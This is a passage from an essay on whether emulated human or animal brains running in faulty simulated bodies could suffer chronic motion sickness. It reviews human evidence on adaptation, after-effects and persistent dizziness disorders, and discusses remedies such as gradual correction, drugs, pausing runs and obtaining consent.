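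Mineault also notes that the map records how many synapses connect each pair of neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each cell. In a simple simulation published in 2024, Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron identical properties and used trial and error to find a single number that set the overall strength of all the connections. Such a model can reproduce some simple responses, but it is far from a copy of a particular fly.

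These are good reasons to deny that the flies are uploads. They are weaker reasons to be certain that the models feel nothing, since a system need not be a faithful copy of a fly to be conscious. But they do remove the main reason for suspecting that the models feel something, which is the functionalist argument. That argument applies to faithful copies, and these models do only a small part of what a fly does.

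Motion sickness is especially unlikely in them. The Doom model receives frames from a game but has no simulated balance organs whose signals could conflict with those frames. If anything in that setup were unpleasant for the model, the stimulus that follows damage would be a more obvious candidate. Even with a complete fly emulation, researchers would first have to find out whether living flies get motion sick and, if so, how they behave.

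## Whether the states would become chronic

Seasickness usually passes within days, even though the ship keeps rolling. If an emulated person adapted to a faulty body in the same way, they would be ill for about a week rather than for life. The argument's fourth premise, that neither adaptation nor repair would end the sickness, therefore needs its own support. There is good evidence about adaptation, because people have spent days or months in surroundings that made them ill. Claims about repair are mostly inference, because nobody has repaired an emulated person's body.

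### What would count as chronic

Doctors call one of the disorders discussed below persistent after one month and another after three months. A reasonable standard for calling an emulation's symptoms chronic is that they occur on most days for three months of simulated time, since that is the time the person lives through. At 1,000 times real time, three months take a little over two hours of wall-clock time, so an operator could miss the whole period during a short absence.

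Sickness could last that long in four ways.

| Course | What keeps the symptoms going | Human example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuing exposure without adaptation | The fault remains and the brain does not learn it | Sailors who never get over seasickness |
| Adaptation followed by after-effects | The brain has learned the fault, and then the fault goes away | Unsteadiness on land after a voyage |
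| A disorder that outlasts its cause | A lasting change in the brain | Travellers who still feel the ship rocking months later |
| Repeated short episodes | Each episode ends, but new ones keep starting | Pilots who return to a simulator after months away |

After-effects are usually too short to count as chronic. They could become chronic if developers changed the simulated body every week, because the person would always be adapting to the latest version.

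### Rotating rooms, orbit and upside-down vision

Johnson (2005), in *Introduction to and Review of Simulator Sickness Research*, a review for the US Army, reports that 95 to 97% of people studied eventually adapt to a new kind of motion. The rest stay sick however long the exposure lasts. Admiral Nelson, for example, suffered from seasickness throughout his naval career. How quickly a person adapts is a consistent trait, so if developers made a thousand copies of one person and gave them all the same faulty body, probably either nearly all of the copies would adapt or nearly none would.

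Slow rotating rooms provide some of the best evidence on long exposure. *Potential benefits and human systems integration of parastronauts with bilateral vestibulopathy* describes a US Navy room where people spent several days. The room was about 6.7 metres across and could turn at up to 20 revolutions per minute (rpm). At 12 rpm, people had to lean about 30 degrees to stand near the wall.

People sitting still in such a room soon stop feeling the rotation, but tilting the head causes a strong illusion. The tilt moves some semicircular canals out of the plane of rotation and others into it. When someone in a room turning anticlockwise tilts their head to the left, the canals signal that the head is pitching backward, while the otoliths signal that it is not. With repeated mild movements, the brain learns what a tilt feels like in this room. *The Neurovestibular Challenges of Astronauts and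 Balance Patients* explains that the same tilt then causes the opposite illusion when the person returns to a stationary room.

Whether people adapt depends greatly on the size of the initial error. The National Research Council describes experiments in which people made many head movements in a room rotating very slowly, and repeated them after each increase of 1 rpm. They reached quite high speeds without getting sick. If the room went straight to 10 rpm, most people would be incapacitated and could not adapt however long they stayed. Johnson's figure of 95 to 97% therefore can't apply to every fault, and an emulated person who woke up in a badly wrong body might never begin to adapt to it.

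*Improved feasibility of astronaut short-radius artificial gravity* (Bretl and Clark, 2020) tested gradual training over a much longer period. Eleven people spun for 25 minutes a day, for up to 50 days, and tilted their heads about every 30 seconds. The experimenters kept the speed close to the point where each person just noticed the illusion. Everyone improved, by an average of 1.17 rpm per session, and the improvement stayed linear throughout. This is encouraging, but the participants spent over 23 hours of each day in a normal world, unlike an emulated person with a faulty body.

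Spaceflight is a better comparison in that respect because weightlessness is constant. It is also a much larger change than any likely error in simulated gravity. Many astronauts feel sick on arrival, usually for a few days, but some crews have lived in orbit for more than a year. On the Skylab space station in the 1970s, astronauts tilted their heads while sitting in a rotating chair. *Back to the future* reports that from the sixth day onward this no longer made them sick, and *Artificial gravity as a countermeasure for mitigating physiological deconditioning* adds that it also no longer disoriented them.

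Some of this immunity may have come from weightlessness, since head movements during rotation are less sickening when gravity is weaker. But the astronauts were still less susceptible than before the flight for several weeks after returning to Earth, which suggests that they had also adapted. Astronauts can become motion sick again when they return, so an emulated brain that has adapted to incorrect simulated gravity may have trouble when the gravity is corrected.

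Distorting spectacles change vision without affecting the inner ear. In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore a lens that turned his view upside down, once for eight days. His early discomfort faded as he learned to move about. When he took the lens off, he recognised the old view at once, but it had a "surprising, bewildering air" for several hours. That sounds a little like derealization, even though his normal view caused it. Stratton was his own only participant, however, and later researchers have argued about how completely his vision adapted.

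### Flight simulators

Most pilots get used to a simulator in about six sessions. Johnson describes helicopter instructors who felt ill in a new simulator, recovered after a few days of teaching in it, and had to adapt all over again when they came back several months later. Adaptation is also specific to the kind of motion, so sailors who have adapted to a destroyer get sick again on an aircraft carrier, which moves differently.

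The largest survey of after-effects that Johnson reviews covered 742 sessions in 11 Navy and Army simulators. Pilots had symptoms after 45% of the sessions and reported how long the symptoms lasted.

| Duration of symptoms | Share of pilots with symptoms |
| --- | --- |
| Under 1 hour | 75% |
| 1 to 2 hours | 6% |
| 2 to 4 hours | 6% |
| 4 to 6 hours | 5% |
| Over 6 hours | 8% |

Symptoms lasted over six hours after roughly 27 of the 742 sessions (3.6%). The general public might do worse, because these were working military pilots, and many trainees who get airsick never finish flight school.

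In another survey, 11% of Cobra helicopter pilots reported delayed effects, most often a false sense of movement. For this reason, several researchers have recommended that pilots not fly for 6 to 12 hours after using a simulator, and that those with severe symptoms stop other duties for up to 24 hours. In 2004, however, the US Army's main helicopter school had such a rule for only one simulator, and it required a wait of just one hour. Johnson found no recorded accident linked to simulator after-effects.

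A person can also stop feeling ill before their balance returns to normal. Pilots reported fewer symptoms over ten sessions in an Apache helicopter simulator, but their balance after each session got worse over the first four. They may have been learning to balance in the simulator at the expense of balancing outside it. The evidence is mixed, because pilots in the same study who had recently used the simulator more were steadier. If the effect is real, an emulated person's report of feeling better would not show that they were ready for a different body.

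In a review of naval training, Geyer and Biggs point out that simulator sickness has persisted in naval aviation even though each generation of simulators is more realistic.

### A working week in virtual reality

In *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week*, Biener, Kalamkar and colleagues (2022) had 16 university staff do their own work in a headset for eight hours a day, five days in a row. The staff also spent a week at an ordinary desk with a similar screen and keyboard, and half of them did the desk week first. Two more people dropped out on their first day in the headset because of migraine, nausea and anxiety.

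Scores on the Simulator Sickness Questionnaire averaged 34 in the headset and 9 at the desk, and the difference was significant on every day of the week. Anxiety was also higher in the headset, and breaks lasted about ten minutes, compared with seven at the desk. Eye tiredness decreased significantly faster in the headset than at the desk, but the corresponding difference for sickness was not significant (p = 0.078). With only 16 people, we can't tell from this result whether they were adapting slowly or not at all.

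At the start of the working day, sickness scores were already higher in the headset week. Symptoms may have carried over from the day before. But participants filled in the questionnaire on the virtual screen, so they were already wearing the headset, and its weight or blurred picture could have raised the scores immediately.

The study is weak evidence about an emulated person. Participants mostly looked at a stationary virtual screen, so they saw few of the moving scenes that cause the strongest conflicts. Many of their complaints may have come from the headset's weight and optics. They also took the headset off each evening, so they switched between the virtual and physical worlds every day.

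*Video Analysis of Behavioral Patterns During Prolonged Work in VR* (2023) describes this as the longest study of its kind at that point. The follow-ups have examined the same week in more detail rather than studying a longer period. *Hold Tight* (2024), for example, analyses video from the first, third and last days. Longer single sessions have involved very few people. Biener and colleagues mention one person who spent 24 hours in virtual reality, including sleep, and two who spent 12 hours and had only mild symptoms. The survey of long-term users described earlier covers six months, but its respondents chose their own hours.

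In *Just Roll with It* (2025), every extra minute in virtual reality raised the odds of a higher sickness score by 11%, while repeated exposure cut the odds by 75%. If the 11% compounds, about 13 extra minutes cancel the benefit of repetition, because 1.11¹³ is roughly 4. This calculation can't be extended to months, since the odds would soon become implausibly high. It does show why short sessions on separate days can make people tolerant when one long session makes them ill, and an emulated person might have only one long session.

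### Which errors a brain can learn

Reason and Brand, whose book Johnson quotes, considered an unchanging stimulus necessary for adaptation. This must mean that the relation between movements and sensations, or at least the general pattern of the motion, has to stay the same. The motion itself can vary, since waves are irregular and most sailors adapt to them.

A simple model shows how this applies to delay. Suppose the brain expects a delay p and the actual delay is d. After each movement, it corrects its expectation by a fraction r of the error:

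new p = p + r(d − p)

If d is fixed and the person begins by expecting no delay, the error after n movements is

d(1 − r)ⁿ

which soon becomes negligible. If d varies at random with a standard deviation of σ, the brain learns the average, and the typical error settles at

σ√(2/(2 − r))

This is slightly more than σ, because the brain keeps adjusting its expectation to random changes that won't recur. The table uses r = 0.1. With that value, the error from a fixed delay nearly disappears in 50 movements, about as many as the monkeys described earlier needed to get used to a resisted head movement.

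| Fault | Delay | Typical error at first | Typical error after 50 movements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed delay | 50 ms every time | 50 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Slow drift | 50 ms, growing by 0.1 ms with each movement | 50 ms | 1.3 ms |
| Jitter | 50 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 10 ms | 51 ms | 10 ms |
| Random glitch | None, except 200 ms in one movement out of 100 | 200 ms at the glitch | About 200 ms at the glitch |

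There is direct evidence that people can adapt to a fixed delay. In the balancing experiment mentioned earlier, *Learning to stand with unexpected sensorimotor delays*, participants could hardly stand at first when a robot delayed the effects of their movements. They improved with training, and afterwards only longer delays made them feel that they were moving unexpectedly.

An emulated person could learn to expect a delay and start some eye movements early when turning their own head, because the motor command comes before the turn. The delay would remain, so their vision would still blur briefly when somebody bumped into them, since no such command would come first.

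Jitter is harder to learn, but it need not cause chronic sickness. In Oman's observer model, the harm depends on the square of the error. Once the brain has learned the average delay, the remaining jitter in the table causes only about 4% as much harm as the whole fault did at first, which might be below the threshold for nausea. Larger jitter could stay above it.

Random glitches are the hardest for the brain to learn, because they come without warning. In this model, each one also disturbs the next movement, because the brain has just raised the delay it expects by 20 ms, but the extra delay does not recur. If glitches are rare, however, they should cause little lasting sickness, for the reasons given in the discussion of faults.

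Adaptation requires good feedback as well as a stable fault. In a rotating room, people who reach for something in the dark miss it at first because the rotation deflects their arm. The National Research Council reports that they soon become accurate if their hand touches a surface at the end of each reach, but adapt much more slowly or not at all if it doesn't. A crude sense of touch in a simulated body could therefore make it harder for an emulated brain to adapt to the body's other faults.

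### Emulations that cannot learn or keep starting again

Everything above assumes a brain that can change. Developers might run an emulation with plasticity switched off, so that the connections between model neurons never change strength. They might do this to save computation, to keep experiments repeatable or because nobody had worked out the rules by which the connections change. In the model above, r would be zero, so a fixed delay of 50 ms would be as surprising after a year as on the first day.

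Some forms of adjustment might still be possible in an emulation whose neural connections cannot change, because the brain can perhaps rely less on a misleading sense by changing the activity of existing circuits. But such an emulation would be unable to form most lasting memories, so the person might feel ill for months while believing each day that the illness had just begun.

Repeated resets would have a similar effect on an emulation that could learn. Suppose a person needs three days to adapt, but every evening the operators restore the state they saved before the first day. The person would keep repeating the first day, and after a year would have been sick for 365 days without remembering any of them. Because each run is short, a rule based only on the length of a run would not detect the accumulated sickness.

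Once an emulated person had adapted to a body, operators could also save that state and start all later runs from it. This would spare later copies the sickness of adapting, as long as the body stayed the same, but somebody would still have to go through it once.

### Disorders that outlast the motion

Healthy people often feel the ground rocking after a voyage, usually for several hours (Van Ombergen, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2015, *Mal de debarquement syndrome*). When the rocking continues for more than a month, doctors diagnose mal de débarquement ("sickness of disembarkation") syndrome. Patients feel that they are rocking, swaying or bobbing for most of the day, even when lying down. Many also have fatigue, poor concentration, nausea, anxiety or depression, according to the patient survey in *Mal de Debarquement Syndrome*.

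When mal de debarquement syndrome follows travel, the rocking starts within 48 hours of leaving the vehicle. *Comprehensive Clinical Profile of Mal De Debarquement Syndrome* counted a journey as significant only if it involved at least two hours of passive motion. *What’s in a Name?* cites a study of 62 patients, 87% of them women, in which 55% had developed the syndrome without such a journey. Of the 28 whose symptoms followed motion, 22 had been on a ship or a plane.

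The syndrome is rarer than the brief version, and nobody fully understands its cause. One theory is that the brain learns to cancel the ship's rocking and then fails to unlearn this on land. This fits the fact that most patients feel better while riding in a car. In 2014 Dai and colleagues treated 24 patients using a related idea. Each patient watched moving stripes while somebody tilted the patient's head from side to side at the speed of the imagined rocking. Seventeen recovered completely or substantially for about a year on average, but the study had no control group.

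Persistent postural-perceptual dizziness is much more common and is among the most frequent diagnoses in specialist dizziness clinics. For a diagnosis, the Bárány Society, an international association of balance researchers, requires dizziness, unsteadiness or non-spinning vertigo on most days for at least three months. The symptoms must get worse when the person stands upright, moves or looks at busy or moving scenes, and they must cause distress or interfere with daily life. The condition usually starts with an inner-ear disease, a panic attack or some other event that causes dizziness, and the dizziness continues after the event has passed. Doctors treat it with balance exercises, antidepressants and cognitive behavioural therapy, which help many patients, although there have been few large controlled trials.

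Patients with this condition usually feel worse during passive motion, which is supposed to distinguish it from mal de débarquement syndrome. *What's in a Name?* points out that the distinction is less clear in practice, because most of these patients report feeling fine when they drive.

For an emulation, these disorders matter more than ordinary seasickness because correcting the simulated body might not cure them. A false canal signal that lasted an hour could, in principle, trigger dizziness that continued for months after engineers had fixed the signal. Pomper and colleagues found signs that people with functional dizziness overestimate motion, and 5 of their 14 patients with that diagnosis met the criteria for the persistent form. Accurate signals might still feel wrong to an emulation of such a person.

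These disorders are also a reason not to assume that most emulated people would become chronically ill. Millions of people travel by sea and air, and very few still feel the motion more than a month afterwards. The evidence supports a small risk of lasting illness after a temporary fault. The risk would be higher for a person who already had migraine, anxiety or dizziness when scanned.

### Drowsiness and apathy without nausea

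Some people in moving vehicles become sleepy, listless and irritable without feeling sick. Graybiel and Knepton named this the sopite syndrome in 1976, from the Latin for putting to sleep. The National Research Council considers it a more serious problem for virtual reality than nausea, because it can outlast the nausea during very long exposure and continue for some time after the exposure ends.

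Johnson quotes wartime observations of an obvious "lack of spontaneity" in sailors who were not openly seasick. People who felt ill could usually still shoot, do arithmetic or solve problems if somebody persuaded them to try. Motion sickness seemed to reduce their willingness to do things much more than their ability.

More recent evidence suggests that ability can suffer too. Zielasko, Rehling and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Immerse and Drive?*, made people sick with a virtual carousel and followed them for 90 minutes afterward. Signs of physical stress increased and performance on a working-memory task declined. The findings may differ because of the tasks used or how hard the participants tried.

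Apathy would be easy to overlook in an emulated person. Someone who answered questions correctly, seldom complained and asked for nothing might seem to have adapted well. Operators who tested only what the person could do when asked would miss the main symptom, a lack of initiative. They would also need to record how often the person started conversations or chose to do something new, and compare this with the person's behavior before the scan.

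### Correcting the fault, at once or in steps

The obvious remedy is to correct the simulated body, but an emulated person who had spent a year adapting to an inaccurate body would experience an accurate one as a new fault. Correcting the position of the eyes reduced both nausea and disorientation in the camera headset experiment by El Chemaly and colleagues, but the participants had not lived with the wrong view long enough to adapt to it.

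Most people who return from sea adjust quickly, so these after-effects would probably be brief, though they might last longer after a long exposure. Researchers sometimes imitate the return from space by spinning people in a centrifuge at about twice normal gravity for an hour or so. *Reducing motion sickness during simulated astronaut post-spaceflight water landings* reports that stronger and longer spinning causes worse symptoms and a slower recovery. Those exposures lasted hours at most, so the effects of a year-long exposure are uncertain.

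Operators could avoid a sudden change by correcting the body in small steps, as in the rotating rooms. If the simulated head were 20% too light, they might add 1% of the correct weight every few days. Perez and colleagues consider gradual exposure more suitable than strict time limits for training helicopter pilots in mixed reality, because real training sessions have to be long. Johnson recommends leaving one to seven days between simulator sessions for the best adaptation.

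The same method could prepare a new emulation for a body that differed from the original. The person would start with a body as close as possible to the old one, and the operators would change it slowly. But the operators would need to know the size of the fault and be able to adjust it, and if they could do that, they could usually remove it altogether. Gradual exposure is therefore most useful when the difference is unavoidable, as with the delay in a distant robot or the weak apparent gravity of a very small body.

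### Silencing the balance signals or the nausea

Switching off the vestibular input might prevent the sickness, since people without working inner ears hardly ever get motion sick. The parastronaut paper discusses a similar idea for spaceflight, sending people who have lost vestibular function on both sides. But an emulated person would at first still expect the signals, and might be left with derealization after the nausea had gone. Even after adapting, they would have blurred vision when moving and trouble balancing in the dark.

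Silencing neurons within the brain model is more promising, at least for nausea, since silencing excitatory neurons in the vestibular nuclei protected mice from most effects of spinning. But those nuclei also help control eye movements and posture, so switching them off would cause some of the same problems as removing the inner ear. Operators could try to silence only the neurons that connect balance signals to nausea, although nobody yet knows exactly which ones those are in humans.

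Drugs show what might happen if nausea were blocked but the sensory conflict remained. Hyoscine (scopolamine) and dimenhydrinate (Dramamine) reduce motion sickness and simulator sickness. Johnson stresses that no drug works for everybody and that all have side effects. Hyoscine can interfere with learning, which might particularly disadvantage someone who needs to adapt.

A newer drug, tradipitant, blocks the receptor for substance P, a signalling molecule involved in vomiting. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in December 2025 to prevent vomiting caused by motion. The approval does not show that the drug prevents disorientation or a sense of unreality.

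If an emulation included the right receptors, operators could block them in only one part of the brain, avoiding side effects that patients can get from drugs, such as a dry mouth. In a model without that chemistry, a simulated drug would have nothing to act on.

Blocking nausea would probably leave much of the problem in place. The wrong balance signal would still blur vision and make the person unsteady, because these effects don't depend on the stomach or the vomiting circuits. Drowsiness and derealization can also occur without nausea. Some derealization might ease if relief from nausea made the person less anxious. But a person who no longer felt sick would have less reason to complain, so operators might leave the fault uncorrected for longer.

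### Restoring an earlier state or pausing the run

Restoring a saved state from before the illness has no equivalent in medicine. It could cure even a disorder that outlasts its cause, as long as the disorder consists of changes in the brain since the state was saved. The operators would have to correct the simulated body first, or the person would become ill again.

Restoring an earlier copy of the brain would also erase everything else the person had learned or experienced since the copy was made. Most people might accept losing an afternoon. Losing two years would erase friendships, skills and decisions, and some would regard it as the death of the person who had lived through those years. Operators might try to restore only the circuits that hold the learned model of the body and leave other memories alone. They would need to know which connections do which job, and the old settings might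 not work in a brain that had changed around them. The suffering would also still have happened, even though nobody would remember it.

Pausing the whole run stops the suffering at once and causes none of its own. It is the safest immediate response to a serious fault because it gives the engineers as much time as they need. But when the run resumes, the person feels exactly as ill as before, with no sense of having rested. If nobody can find the fault, the engineers must either restart someone who will be ill or leave them paused indefinitely, which for that person would be hard to distinguish from death.

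Operators would also have to pause the emulated brain, its simulated body and its surroundings together. Johnson reports that pilots get sicker when instructors often freeze the simulator in mid-flight or suddenly move the simulated aircraft to another place. The scene then stops or jumps while the pilot's brain keeps working.

These remedies make permanent sickness much less likely than the comparison with an inescapable headset suggests. But they depend on operators who notice the problem, know how to correct it and are willing to pay for the fix. Early emulations might have none of these protections, especially if they were animals or if nobody was checking on them.

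### Who could consent

A person could agree before the scan to some risk of sickness, as volunteers do for experiments on living people. But a volunteer in a rotating room can ask to get out, and researchers can tell them roughly what earlier participants felt. The first person to be emulated would have no earlier reports to go on. The emulated person might also change their mind after waking up, and holding them to the original's promise would be hard to justify.

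It would be better to ask the emulated person, preferably while they felt well. An apathetic person might agree to anything, and a severely nauseated one might agree to a restoration they would otherwise refuse. Emulated animals could not consent, so someone else would have to decide for them, perhaps under the rules that already govern experiments on living animals.

Operators could give the emulated person a control that paused the run, and agree with them in advance what would happen next. The person might, for example, allow repairs to the body but not changes to their memory. This would work only if they trusted the operators to restart them. If the operators restored the person to an earlier state, the person would not remember refusing to continue, so the operators would need to keep a record of the refusal outside the emulation and tell the person about it before asking again.
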